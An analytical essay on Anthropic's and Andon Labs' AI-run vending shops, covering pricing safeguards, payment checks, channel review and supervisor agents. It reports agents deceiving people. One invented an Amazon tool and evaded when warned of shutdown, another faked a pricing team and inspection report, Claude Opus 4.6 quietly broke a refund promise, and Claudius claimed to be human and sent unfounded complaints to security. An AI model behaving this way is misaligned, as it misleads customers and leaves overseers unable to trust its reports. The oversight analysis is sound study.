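Claudius's offers were hard to detect automatically because it made them in ordinary sentences. A program can easily recognise a 25% code, but "$1 for a Tesla Cybertruck" doesn't contain the word "discount". Andon Labs could hold back every message that mentions a price, which would make customers wait, or have another model look for offers, which would miss some. Petersson's comments to The Cognitive Revolution about blocking and editing some replies suggest that Andon Labs had at least begun to try screening messages.

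It would be easier to make the agent's chat messages non-binding. The shop could tell customers that only a price on the iPad or a payment link is valid, and that the agent cannot hire anyone, lend money or make contracts about future prices. The software would then have to check only the prices and links. Some customers wouldn't read the notice, and a court might not accept it in every case, but it would cover the onion contract and the security job, which a price floor would not. For a shop of this size, a price floor and a clear notice would probably have prevented most of the problems described in this section without a person having to read every message.

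### The helpfulness explanation

Anthropic's main explanation for this generosity is that Claude was trained to be helpful. In June 2025 the company speculated that this training had made Claudius far too willing to grant requests immediately. In December it suspected that the training had also caused many of the problems in phase two, and compared the agents' business decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice.

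Andon Labs, which ran the shops, called all its agents very sycophantic (too eager to please) and attributed this to their training as chatbots. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur, who might wait to see whether five other customers wanted a product before getting it. Claudius got the product when one customer asked. Petersson said a helpful assistant would also naturally say yes to someone who asked for an item for free.

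This explanation has some merit because it accounts for Claudius agreeing with its critics as well as with people who wanted bargains. Claudius accepted the argument against the staff discount, then agreed to the next requests for discounts. Seymour Cash similarly welcomed both the onion contract and the later correction.

The agent showed the same eagerness in its Happy Hour messages. A customer had asked it to begin its messages with scores for the customer's trust and business value. The agent gave Ben ten out of ten on both while he persuaded it to give him nearly $49,000 of credit. Andon Labs thought the agent was paying far more attention to these scores than to profit.

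Some of Claudius's mistakes look more like poor business judgement than excessive kindness. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also went on charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. Andon Labs wrote that the Happy Hour showed a lack of general reasoning as well as a failure to pursue profit.

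The pattern is also hard to interpret because customers asked for lower prices far more often than they offered to pay extra. An agent that gave in at random would still have made most of its mistakes in their favour. In phase one Claudius couldn't see its costs, so it may have set some low prices out of ignorance. Prices went up in phase two when Anthropic made it check them, without any special training for the job, though the models and tools were also changing. A proper test would compare models with different amounts of helpfulness training in the same shop, with the same tools and customers, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports one.

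Newer Claude models have behaved differently in simulations. The founders told Latent Space about a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product. The model considered being honest but decided that every dollar mattered, and it never paid the refund of about $3.50. The run used the newer version of their simulated business, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a simulated year of trading with difficulties such as hostile suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of a variant in which several agents run rival businesses.

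Simulated customers who send a complaint are easier to ignore than colleagues who keep arguing on Slack, so we can't infer from these results how the same models would have treated Ben. Petersson thinks that newer reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful outcomes, has made them less like assistants. If he is right, the helpfulness explanation may still be correct for the models that ran Claudius in 2025, but it can't apply to all Claude models.

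The agent also never paid the refund it had promised, and nobody checked whether it had. Neither a price floor nor a limit on discounts would have caught this, because breaking the promise saved the business money. To catch it, someone would have had to compare what the agent told the customer with what it later paid.

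## Invented payment details and false statements about its own powers

For a time in phase one, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had hallucinated. The shop took payments through Venmo, so customers had no reason to find the instruction odd. Anthropic describes the episode in part of one sentence and does not mention it again in the December report.

Claudius gave customers the instruction "for a time", which can't have been longer than phase one, about five weeks. Anthropic does not say how many customers received it, how many followed it, how anyone noticed, whether anyone lost money, or whether the account existed. Claudius made up the details, but they could have matched a stranger's account, in which case the stranger would have received the money. Otherwise, a customer who searched for the account would have found nothing and probably asked again.

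The published part of the system prompt has spaces for Claudius's name, its email address and the locations of its storage and machine, but none for a Venmo account. If the rest of the prompt had none either, Claudius had to get the correct account name elsewhere and keep it in its notes. A model that has to tell a customer where to send money may well invent a plausible account name if there is none in its context window. This explanation is a guess, since Anthropic offers none.

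Landymore's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* repeats Lewis-Kraus's mistake of saying that Claude sent the money itself. Lewis-Kraus partly blames those payments for the shop's cash-flow problems. That may still be right, since a shop also runs short of cash when customers take the goods and pay a stranger.

### Why a spending limit cannot catch a wrong payee

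Suppose a customer orders an item that sells for $50 and costs the shop $40. Claudius tells the customer on Slack to send $50 to a Venmo account. The customer opens Venmo on their own phone, enters the account name and sends the money, and Venmo credits whoever holds that account.

Claudius has only sent a Slack message, which it could do without approval. The shop's balance has not changed, so software that checks orders against the balance has nothing to reject. The person who approves purchases sees an ordinary $40 order that should make a $10 profit.

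If the shop believes that the customer has paid and hands over the goods, it loses the $40 it spent on them. If it waits for money that never comes, the customer loses $50 and gets nothing. The limits on Claudius's spending capped the shop's losses but not its customers', because customers paid from their own accounts.

The error is also hard to spot afterwards. In the shop's records, a customer who paid the wrong account looks the same as one who didn't pay, and an honour system has some non-payers anyway. A security camera might have shown someone using a phone, but probably not the payee's name. Matching every order against the money received would have exposed the problem, but only after the first customer had paid the wrong account.

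### Taking the payee out of the agent's hands

The simplest safeguard is a checkout that takes payment directly, or a sign on the fridge with the shop's account name. The newsroom machine had such a checkout, a touch-screen where customers paid by card or phone, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* (roughly, "This is what happened when an AI agent was put in charge of the office snack machine"), a Hebrew version of Stern's article. Journalists could argue with the agent about the price, but whoever set up the screen had already decided where the money went.

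At Anthropic, a sign at the fridge naming a fixed payee would have protected someone buying a can of Coke Zero. It would have done less for someone who ordered a tungsten cube from their desk and wanted to pay there, because they had Claudius's message in front of them and might never have looked at the sign.

The payment-link tool from phase two suits special orders better. Normally, developers connect such a tool to one account, and the agent supplies only an amount and a description. The tool returns a link that the customer opens to pay. The agent can still ask for the wrong amount, but the tool has no field for a payee.

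Anthropic does not describe its tool in this much detail. It added the tool to protect the shop from customers who didn't pay. The tool probably also protects against invented accounts, but Anthropic doesn't claim this and didn't test for it. The December report mentions no new case of an invented account, which is mildly encouraging, although the report isn't meant to list every error.

An agent with a tool for generating links can still make one up. One of Andon Labs' agents, running on gpt-oss-20b, sent Petersson a made-up Google Drive link to a file that did not exist. A made-up payment link would most likely lead to an error page, and the customer would not lose any money. A made-up Venmo name is riskier because it might belong to someone.

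The remaining option is a program that reads each Slack message before it appears, looks for account names, bank details and payment links, and holds back any message containing one that is not on an approved list. This is much easier than screening for bad prices, because the right price varies with the item while a small shop has only one or two right accounts. The filter would have stopped the invented Venmo account, provided Claudius wrote the name in a form the program recognised, and it would stop links typed by hand. It would miss an instruction such as "just Venmo the person who fills the fridge".

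An office shop would probably have needed only a payment screen for goods on the shelf, payment links generated by a tool for everything else, and a notice that no other way of paying was valid. A filter is worth the trouble mainly when the customers are strangers, who can't ask a colleague whether an account looks right.

### The Amazon tool that did not exist

A customer who asks Claudius where to pay is relying on it for a fact that someone else decided. A supervisor who asks an agent what tools it has is doing the same, and Andon Labs published an example of this going badly.

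The agent ran on GPT-5. Backlund asked how it was using Amazon "in a headless mode", meaning through a browser with no visible window. It replied that an internal script logged into Andon Labs' company account with saved credentials, put the item in the cart, set the quantity and delivery address, and stopped at the last page, where a person had to click the button to place the order. When Backlund asked for more detail, the agent named the software the script used and said the login details were stored in a secure vault.

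There was no such tool. Backlund told the agent so and asked whether it was lying. It answered "No deception intended" and said the tool didn't appear in the list visible on Slack because the script ran on a separate server. He asked for the tool's name and inputs. The agent gave a name, five inputs with their formats, and a list of what the tool returned, including a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes.

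Backlund then warned that Andon Labs might replace its model, monitor it intensely or shut it down, and asked if it was completely sure. The agent did not answer the question. To "avoid confusion", it offered to stop preparing carts unless he turned the feature back on, then went straight to the next order, a $299 Apple Watch.

The story was more convincing because part of it was true, since a person did have to complete each purchase. But a supervisor who believed the rest would have thought that the agent could get into a company Amazon account, and might have wasted a day investigating the stolen-password risk that this implied. The person placing the orders might also have checked the item and address less carefully, believing a script had already filled them in. And the agent's offer to stop preparing carts would have looked like a concession, although it had never been able to prepare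 them.

Further questioning was unlikely to settle whether the script existed, because the agent could explain away any gap. It had already said that the script ran out of sight, which would explain why the tool was missing from the visible list. People can check what an agent is permitted to do in its configuration, which includes the tools that the developers connected and the accounts and passwords those tools can use, and what it has done in the logs, where each tool call leaves a record. If the cart script had been real, the developers would have had its code, and the Amazon account would have shown the logins.

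The tool list fully shows what the agent could do only when the tools are narrow. A tool that changes prices on an iPad can do little else, but a web browser can send a message or fill in a form on almost any site. If the agent had a browser, the investigator also needs its history and the records of the outside accounts it could reach. The agent's own description of what it did may still help the investigator decide where to look.

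### The invented pricing team

Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a similar question. He complained that he was the only customer who did not work for the company, and asked who on the agent's team made sure prices were fair to everyone. The agent described a Pricing and Finance Team with a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst. It said that at least two of them reviewed every price change and that the process was "documented and audited regularly".

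When Petersson asked who was on the pricing team, the agent named four people, including Alex Martinez, the pricing lead, and Luis Gomez, the business analyst. None of them existed. Claudius also invented people and meetings during its identity episode in phase one, but the pricing team is more troubling for anyone judging containment because the agent invented a safeguard. A customer who believed it would have thought four people were checking prices.

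In another exchange with an agent on the same model, Petersson asked for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which didn't exist. The agent sent the made-up Google Drive link and a summary that gave an inspection date of 31 July 2025, reported no fire hazards and mentioned that someone had fixed some worn cabinet hinges. It said it had also emailed him the PDF.

This invention is harmless in a shop with a fridge, but it could get someone hurt in a business where an inspection record decides whether people may use a building or a machine. As with the tool list, the remedy is to get the record from the inspector or from a file that the agent can't write to.

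### Error, deception and role-play

Andon Labs says that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness, and treats most of its agents' false statements as unintentional. An agent may misinform a customer about a special order because the right information no longer fits in its context window, or because it forgot to check with a tool. It usually apologises and corrects itself when someone points out the mistake. The firm puts the Amazon tool, the pricing team and the inspection document in a different group, which "more closely resembles intentional deception". In nearly all the examples of this kind that it has found, the agent invented something to please a customer.

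The firm's announcement, *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs Safety Report*, omits the caution and uses the term "deliberate deception", for which the evidence is uneven.

An agent's reaction to a challenge is a poor guide to its intent. These agents agreed so readily that an apology might show only that someone had complained. Persisting in a false claim is ambiguous too, because a model's earlier answers remain in its context window and it tends to stay consistent with them. Andon Labs published the GPT-5 agent's messages but not its reasoning, so persistence is nearly the only evidence of that agent's intent.

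The gpt-oss-20b cases are stronger because the firm did publish the reasoning. Before naming the pricing team, the model noted that it had no actual names and decided to choose generic ones. Before claiming to have emailed the inspection report, it wrote, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did," so it had not merely forgotten what it could do. Even so, the reasoning is muddled. The model considered asking Petersson for the file's name or location, which would have been a reasonable reply, and it kept returning to what its policy allowed. The announcement includes only a few damning phrases from several hundred words of this reasoning.

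Written reasoning may also be incomplete. Andon Labs tells its reasoning models to output a summary of their thinking, but concedes that a more capable model could leave out its real motives after realising that people read the summary.

Lewis-Kraus offers another reading in the Fresh Air radio interview *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). He came to think of these models as actors who improvise from whatever cues they get. He had watched Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, instruct Claude to steer every conversation towards bananas and keep the instruction secret. When Batson asked why bananas kept coming up, Claude denied having mentioned them. Batson said the model might be lying, but that there were other interpretations.

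Role-play is a good explanation for the invented pricing team. Petersson's question assumed that the team existed, and a model playing a company's spokesman would naturally make one up. Role-play may also explain the Amazon tool, since Backlund's first published question assumed that the agent was already using the site. But Andon Labs shortened some of its examples, so the agent may have raised the subject itself. A fair test would ask some agents who is on the pricing team and others whether anyone reviews prices. If the inventions mostly disappeared with the neutral wording, leading questions would explain much of the problem. Andon Labs reports no such comparison and doesn't say how often its agents made things up. None of its three published cases involves a Claude model, so the cases are weak evidence about Claudius in particular.

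In later simulations, Claude models made false statements that served profit rather than pleasing a customer. A slide from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) reproduces what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to itself about the refund it never paid: "I told Bonnie I'd refund her but I actually didn't send the payment." The model may have meant the promise when it made it, but when it wrote this, it knew the customer had been misled. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids while competing against other agents. Anyone reviewing that agent's purchases would have had to check the bids with the suppliers.

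## Messages to staff and to outsiders

Claudius's best-known false statement about itself was that it was human. It said this between 31 March and 1 April 2025, in the third week of phase one. Some of its messages from those two days reached Anthropic employees within seconds, while others reached only the experimenters.

### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person worked there, and the conversation had never happened. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius became "quite irked", as Anthropic puts it, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

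People at Andon Labs read that threat. Claudius believed it was writing emails, but Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his colleagues were answering on Slack. Claudius couldn't have replaced them by itself, because its email tool was simulated and an offer to a competitor would have gone to Andon Labs.

The argument continued overnight. Claudius claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Claudius seems to have made this claim only to Andon Labs, but it then began to write as if it were human in other conversations too.

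On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Petersson recalls that it said it would be at the machine at 11:30 a.m. These messages went to Anthropic employees over Slack, so somebody could have gone there and waited for a delivery. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. According to Petersson, Claudius insisted that it was a real person and became rather hostile.

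Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, but the tool could deliver them to no one beyond Andon Labs. Anthropic does not say whether security received anything, and somebody may have passed the messages on or told the team what was happening. Anthropic has not published the emails, so it is unclear whether Claudius was reporting itself, Andon Labs or the employees who had contradicted it.

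Claudius used the date, April Fool's Day, to explain why it had claimed to be human. It wrote in its notes that it had met Anthropic security, a meeting that never took place, and learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person as a joke. Petersson says the notes included a kind of transcript, and that Claudius concluded it should apologise to everyone it had offended. Only Claudius and the experimenters could read the notes, but Claudius then gave the same explanation to baffled employees on Slack. After that it stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

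Anthropic writes that Claudius eventually realised it was April Fool's Day. Petersson remembers that an employee, by then very uncomfortable, asked whether it was all an April Fool's joke, and that Claudius took up the idea. If he is right, the employee accidentally gave Claudius the explanation that ended the episode, and the same confusion in May might have lasted longer. Petersson also says the episode lasted more than 36 hours. Counted from the afternoon of 31 March, that would extend it into 2 April, slightly later than Anthropic's dates allow. He was speaking months afterwards, so Anthropic's dates are probably more accurate.

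Nobody knows why an invented meeting ended the episode. Petersson suggested that the notes might have contained the right words to cancel out the earlier conversation, but added that he was no expert on this. Backlund had seen a smaller example. Claudius once mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference, and employees asked it to invite the friend to speak at the office. It replied that it didn't know the person very well and wouldn't feel comfortable asking. In both cases Claudius made something up to cover for an earlier invention. The April Fool's story also let Claudius admit to being an AI and still have an excuse for everything it had said.

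### The FBI report and the MIT email

The agent that tried to write to the FBI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Vending-Bench simulation, not Claudius. CBS News correctly places the message in an earlier simulation but calls the agent Claudius.

That run lasted about 18 simulated days, the shortest of the five with this model. The simulation ended a business only when it couldn't pay its daily fee for ten days in a row, but the agent believed that ten days without sales would end it. The agent wrote to an imaginary executive team before it announced the closure, and afterwards complained about the $2 daily fee to "All Departments". It then addressed a report of "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It counted $24 as stolen, which was twelve days of fees.

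The FBI could not reply, because the simulation generated replies only from wholesalers whose email addresses existed in the real world. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund hadn't programmed any way for the FBI to respond. He said the agent became more existential after getting no reply and began writing in capitals. The excerpts that Backlund and Petersson published only partly support this, because the agent was already using capitals in its subject lines before it wrote to the FBI.

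Another possible cause is that the simulation sent an automatic message telling the agent to continue its mission whenever it didn't use a tool. The agent replied that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. Later it announced that the laws of physics made the business impossible. The run continued for about 700 messages after the FBI email, and the agent's last message was blank.

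The email to MIT came from one of Andon Labs' real shops, possibly one of Anthropic's. A customer pretending to have a $1 million budget asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote to the office that handles business partnerships for MIT's computer science laboratory. It introduced Vendings and Stuff as "a B2B services company", referred to "our client" and asked for a meeting about licences. Andon Labs stopped the email at human review.

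According to Petersson, the agent told MIT that it was restocking its vending machine and had $1 million to spend, but the published email mentions neither the machine nor the money. It reads like an ordinary business enquiry, and a reviewer who saw nothing else might well have approved it. To see the problem, the reviewer needed to know that the sender sold snacks and that the client was probably joking. Andon Labs does not say how much of this the reviewer could see, or why the reviewer rejected the email.

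### Simulated, reviewed and open channels

A simulated channel protects outsiders even when nobody is monitoring it. Claudius argued with Andon Labs through the night of 31 March, when a reviewer might have been asleep. The emails to security the next morning would have been harmless even if nobody had looked at them for hours. The same is true of the FBI report.

A reviewed channel lets useful messages through, but it needs a reviewer with time and enough context. One odd email to MIT takes little time to reject, but "many emails" in one morning would take longer, and a tired reviewer is more likely to approve something by mistake. Reviewers may also have an interest in the outcome. On 1 April, Claudius's emails to security could reach only Andon Labs, the firm it had been quarrelling with. If Andon Labs had run the email tool as a reviewed channel, its staff would have decided whether a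 complaint about them went through.

Most complaints of this kind from a confused agent will be false, but an experimenter can't assume they all will be. A customer might threaten somebody on Slack, and the agent might be the first to report it. Someone at Anthropic who wasn't involved in the project could read anything addressed to security. That person could also tell the agent that its message had arrived, avoiding the silence that may have made the FBI run worse.

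Anthropic saw a wider risk in how quickly Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs. It compared this with its own researchers' findings that models can be too righteous and over-eager, in ways that could endanger legitimate businesses. Claudius's report to the FBI, in which it treated an ordinary fee as a crime, is a good example.

Claudius sent the messages that troubled people on 1 April over Slack, the open channel, but employees also used Slack to correct it. They could immediately tell Claudius that it had no body, and one of them may have given it the idea that ended the episode. The agent that wrote to the FBI had no one to tell it that the fee was legitimate. An open channel may therefore be reasonable inside an office where everyone knows they are talking to an AI, but a poor choice for messages to MIT, whose staff would not know who was writing.

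These channels were separate for the recipients, but what happened in one could affect what Claudius wrote in another. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius's belief that it was human started in the conversation with Backlund and "trickled into" simultaneous conversations with customers. Although the simulated email tool could stop Claudius's messages from reaching outsiders, it couldn't keep an argument with Andon Labs from affecting what Claudius told customers.

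Backlund told Latent Space that in phase two Andon Labs split the agent into several branches, each with a history specialised for its own Slack thread. This was meant to serve customers better when there were ten requests at once. It should also have made a quarrel in one thread less likely to affect the others, although the branches shared some memory and could still have passed on a false note such as the one about the security meeting.

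### Deception as a possible cause

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion, though it says Claudius had found out about some of the deception, including the use of Slack. It doesn't say when Claudius found out.

The deception could plausibly have started the quarrel. Claudius wrote in the style of formal business emails, and Backlund answered in a few words, as people do on Slack. Claudius complained that Backlund was communicating unprofessionally and eventually told Andon Labs that their agreement was over. If it had known it was on Slack, it would have had less reason to find short replies rude. If Claudius had already found out that the experimenters had misled it about the channel, it also had some reason to doubt them when they said Sarah didn't exist.

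But the deception can't easily explain the timing. Claudius had mistaken Slack for email since the shop opened at least 18 days earlier, and Anthropic doesn't report correcting this before Claudius recovered. Claudius's errors also had little to do with what the experimenters were hiding. They had misled it about Slack and the wholesalers, but its system prompt plainly described it as "a digital agent" that needed humans for physical tasks. Claudius also invented the friend from the snack conference as part of its own past, which the difference between Slack and email hardly explains.

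Anthropic also mentions that models can be unpredictable in long-context settings, where they work with a great deal of earlier text. Backlund likewise told Latent Space that the main lesson of Vending-Bench was that very full context windows made models break down. His own paper casts some doubt on this. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up. But when Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of memory, the agents with more memory did worse.

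The content of the history may have mattered more than its length. Claudius's claim to have signed a contract in person became part of its history, and Claudius may then have stuck to that claim the way the GPT-5 agent stuck to its Amazon tool. This would explain why the story grew, but not why it began.

The deception about Slack probably helped to start the quarrel but doesn't explain the agent's claims about a blazer and tie. Andon Labs could have tested this by making many copies of the agent with its history up to the afternoon of 31 March, telling half of them that they were on Slack, and counting how many in each group claimed to be human. No such result has appeared.

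Misleading Claudius about Slack also had no safety benefit. The description was probably left over from the simulation, and one true sentence in the system prompt could have replaced it. Playing the wholesaler did protect outside firms, but the experimenters could have told Claudius that its orders went to Andon Labs, which would buy the goods from wholesalers on its behalf. Claudius would still have had to choose the products and set the prices.

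That honest version would not have shown the experimenters how Claudius writes to someone it takes for an outsider. Such evidence is useful, but only while the agent believes the story. Andon Labs takes the same risk when it tells its agents that nobody else can read their private notes and then monitors those notes. This may reveal things that an agent would otherwise leave out, but an agent that found out would have a reason to stop writing them down.

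The other danger is that an agent learns one tool is fake and starts to suspect the rest. This would spoil a test in a simulation, but in a shop with real customers, an agent that thought everything was simulated might take someone's money without ordering the goods.

### What simulated suppliers left untested

The agent never dealt with a supplier that had its own interests to protect, either in Vending-Bench or in phase one. Petersson said that the models playing suppliers in Vending-Bench were told little more than to act as the supplier of a product and answer emails accordingly. They were not trying to cheat the agent or drive a hard bargain. In phase one, Andon Labs played the wholesaler and wanted the experiment to continue.

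Andon Labs was unusually patient. Backlund said that Claude tried to get the firm fired a couple of times, and joked that they wouldn't leave. An ordinary restocking company that read "our agreement is over" might have stopped coming, soon leaving the shop's fridge empty. The experiment couldn't show whether Claudius would have noticed its mistake in that case, or how it would have repaired the relationship.

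A Vending-Bench run with Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some idea of the messages a real supplier might have received. The agent paid for an order, checked its stock once before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. The supplier had sent everything, but the agent wrote to him every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's notice. It demanded $30,926.50, of which only $272.50 was a refund for the goods.

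A real supplier would probably have blocked the agent or called a lawyer. The supplier might also have sent proof of delivery, which could have ended the matter on the first day or made the agent's messages angrier. We can't tell from the simulation, because the supplier was played by a model with no business to lose.

Andon Labs could have learned more without much risk by letting the agent email a few real suppliers who knew that an AI was writing and had agreed to take part. A person would have reviewed each email, approving routine questions about prices and holding back anything threatening. Andon Labs later went further with a café agent that sent real emails. Anthropic wrote in its December report that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far", which was part of its reason for opening a real shop, but the shop's dealings with suppliers were still simulated in phase one.

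### The staff who received the messages

Anthropic warns that behaviour like this could distress the customers and co-workers of an AI agent in the real world. It presents this mostly as a future problem, but Petersson's account suggests that at least one person was already unhappy on 1 April. Claudius's customers worked at an AI company, and many had spent weeks trying to trick it. Workers who know less about language models would find it harder to tell a malfunction from a prank or a hacked account, particularly on April Fools' Day.

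The apology was also misleading, because an employee who believed it would have thought Anthropic's security team had tampered with the agent for fun. The published accounts do not record whether anyone told the staff that this was false as well. Somebody should have, because staff could easily believe an agent that sounded normal again.

It is also unclear why nobody intervened for so long. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said that such an agent sometimes needs a hard reset, and Petersson answered that Claudius had reset itself. Backlund later told Latent Space that the code from the simulation had made the agent hard to restart. He did not connect this with the identity episode, but the difficulty may have been one reason to wait, and curiosity about what Claudius would do next may have been another.

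An experimenter who gives an agent an open channel to staff should be able to close it without shutting down the agent. Andon Labs could have disconnected Claudius from the customers' Slack channel, posted a short notice and continued studying the agent's conversation with Andon Labs' own employees. It would help to decide in advance when to close the channel, such as when an agent tells a customer it is human and insists on it after being corrected.

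Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs describes what it told the staff before the shop opened. A short message would have covered most of what they needed to know. Such a message should say that an AI runs the shop, that the AI may invent people, meetings and promises, and that only a person can deliver anything. It should also name someone who can confirm what is true and switch the agent off, and tell employees that the experimenters read their conversations with the agent and may publish extracts.

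The security team would need separate instructions explaining that emails from the agent won't arrive, so that nobody relies on the agent to report a theft or a threat. Andon Labs' employees would need to agree on how to answer the agent when it makes a false claim about itself. If the agent thinks it is writing formal emails, their answers should ideally be longer than a few words.

The experimenters cannot tell staff everything about a simulated channel. Hundreds of people could write to Claudius, and if they had all known that its emails went to Andon Labs, one of them would soon have mentioned it to the agent. The experimenters could tell staff only that they control what the agent sends outside the company, which is true and would reassure staff without explaining how the email tool works.

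This warning would have made the experiment only slightly less realistic, as the employees already knew they were dealing with Claude. It would matter most when the agent wrote about a particular person. In phase two, Claudius wanted to demand payment from unknown thieves. If a customer had given it a name, it could have accused an employee on Slack before anyone had checked. Staff should know beforehand that such an accusation comes from the agent alone and that the company has not investigated it.

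## Supervision by a second agent, monitors and fixed procedures

In phase two, a CEO agent named Seymour Cash supervised Claudius. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius wasn't putting the shop's finances first, so he and Backlund wanted another agent to keep track of it. They made that agent's prompt as capitalistic as they could. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the prompt asked for an evil, super-efficient CEO who would build a vending empire.

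Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel and was supposed to get Seymour Cash's approval for every financial decision.

### The CEO's record

After Seymour Cash arrived as CEO, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but Anthropic also found that it approved such requests about eight times as often, which means more than 800 approvals.

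A high approval rate isn't necessarily a fault. Claudius may have stopped asking for things it expected the CEO to refuse, and some customers will have had good reasons for wanting their money back. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled while discounts fell by 80%, and a refund usually costs a shop more than a discount does. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 each month, at a cost of $700. After these changes, it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, still at a cost of $700. The amounts are invented, because Anthropic published only the proportions, but they show how the CEO could have cut discounts sharply without saving any money.

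Payment links may explain some of the extra refunds, since a shop that takes payment early has more to refund when an order isn't completed.

The shop doesn't seem to have followed the CEO's rule against margins below 50% either. A 50% margin usually means that profit makes up half the price, so an item that costs the shop $10 must sell for at least $20. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the margin on the best-selling product, a branded stress ball, at a little over 40%, and the shop lost about 50% on its branded hats. Some of those sales may have come before the rule, but a program that enforced it would have rejected the price of the hats.

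Seymour Cash also got a subtraction wrong. In a status message that Anthropic published, it gave Claudius a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was really $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. The CEO may have miscalculated or copied one of the figures from a different moment. A spreadsheet would have calculated the gap correctly. The mistake did no harm in a message that was mainly encouragement ("Build the empire"), but the same agent was deciding what the shop could afford to give away.

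### Two copies of the same model

Anthropic concluded that the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, hadn't helped much and might have been a hindrance. It noted that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect of two agents built on the same model.

A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If Claudius fell for one trick in ten, a supervisor that also fell for one in ten, but independently of Claudius, would reduce the number that succeed to one in a hundred. A supervisor that fell for exactly the same tricks would stop none of them. Seymour Cash refused some requests, so its mistakes didn't completely overlap with Claudius's, but neither agent stopped the onion contract.

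The CEO, Seymour Cash, also heard about customers from Claudius, which those customers had already persuaded. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash would start out tough about margins, Claudius would reply that the customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held much the same view of whatever they were discussing.

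Petersson hypothesizes that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, whatever their prompts told them to be. When they talked to each other for hours, their own messages filled the context window and pushed out news from customers, and they drifted back towards their trained behaviour. Some mornings the founders discovered that the agents had been talking all night. In one message, Seymour Cash announced "eternal transcendence" and summed up 12 hours and 47 minutes of work as a rise from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline". When the founders grouped the agents' messages by similarity, one group consisted of religious or existential messages. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped most of this.

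Using another company's model as the CEO might have reduced the overlap. Andon Labs ran six models in its machines, but there is no account of one supervising a shop run by another. Even a very different model would have had trouble if Claudius was its only source of information about the customer.

Seymour Cash had a more basic weakness as a gate because its orders were only messages. In August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that its agents had worked under a CEO for months without once trying to overrule or sidestep it. By 2026 the agents could buy from Amazon themselves, and Backlund told Latent Space about a time when Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy something because the CEO would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had finished. It then cheerfully reported the order directly below the CEO's angry instruction, and Seymour Cash replied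 that this was the third time. Claudius wasn't defying the CEO, but nothing in the checkout made it wait for the CEO's messages.

Anthropic was happier with Clothius, the merchandise agent, and thought this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Clothius handled T-shirts and stress balls, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Dividing the work this way can help even when both agents have the same faults, because neither has to catch the other's mistakes.

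### Why the before-and-after figures prove little

The fall in discounts is the best evidence that Seymour Cash helped, but the shop's models and tools changed during the same period. Anthropic also improved the prompts, and says this alone helped reduce unwise discounts. Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which could also have reduced the number of discounts.

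The timing gives little reason to credit the CEO, Seymour Cash, with the shop's profits. Its status message refers to the third quarter, and Andon Labs' report of 28 August describes a CEO arrangement that had already lasted for months. At that time, none of the firm's agents had made a meaningful profit. The Decoder reads Anthropic's weekly chart as showing steady profits only from October. If the CEO did improve profits, the effect took a long time to appear, and later changes are at least as likely to explain the improvement.

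Anthropic had shops in three cities and could have run one of them without the CEO for a few weeks. The comparison would have been rough, since staff in London and San Francisco might not have haggled equally hard, but it would have been more informative than comparing spring with autumn.

### The vote that elected a member of staff

The founders asked Claudius to hold a vote among Anthropic's staff to name the new CEO. Petersson recalled on Latent Space that one man suggested Jimmy Apples and convinced Claudius that he was in touch with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee had voted for the name. Claudius added 164,000 votes to the total and called the result revolutionary for democracy.

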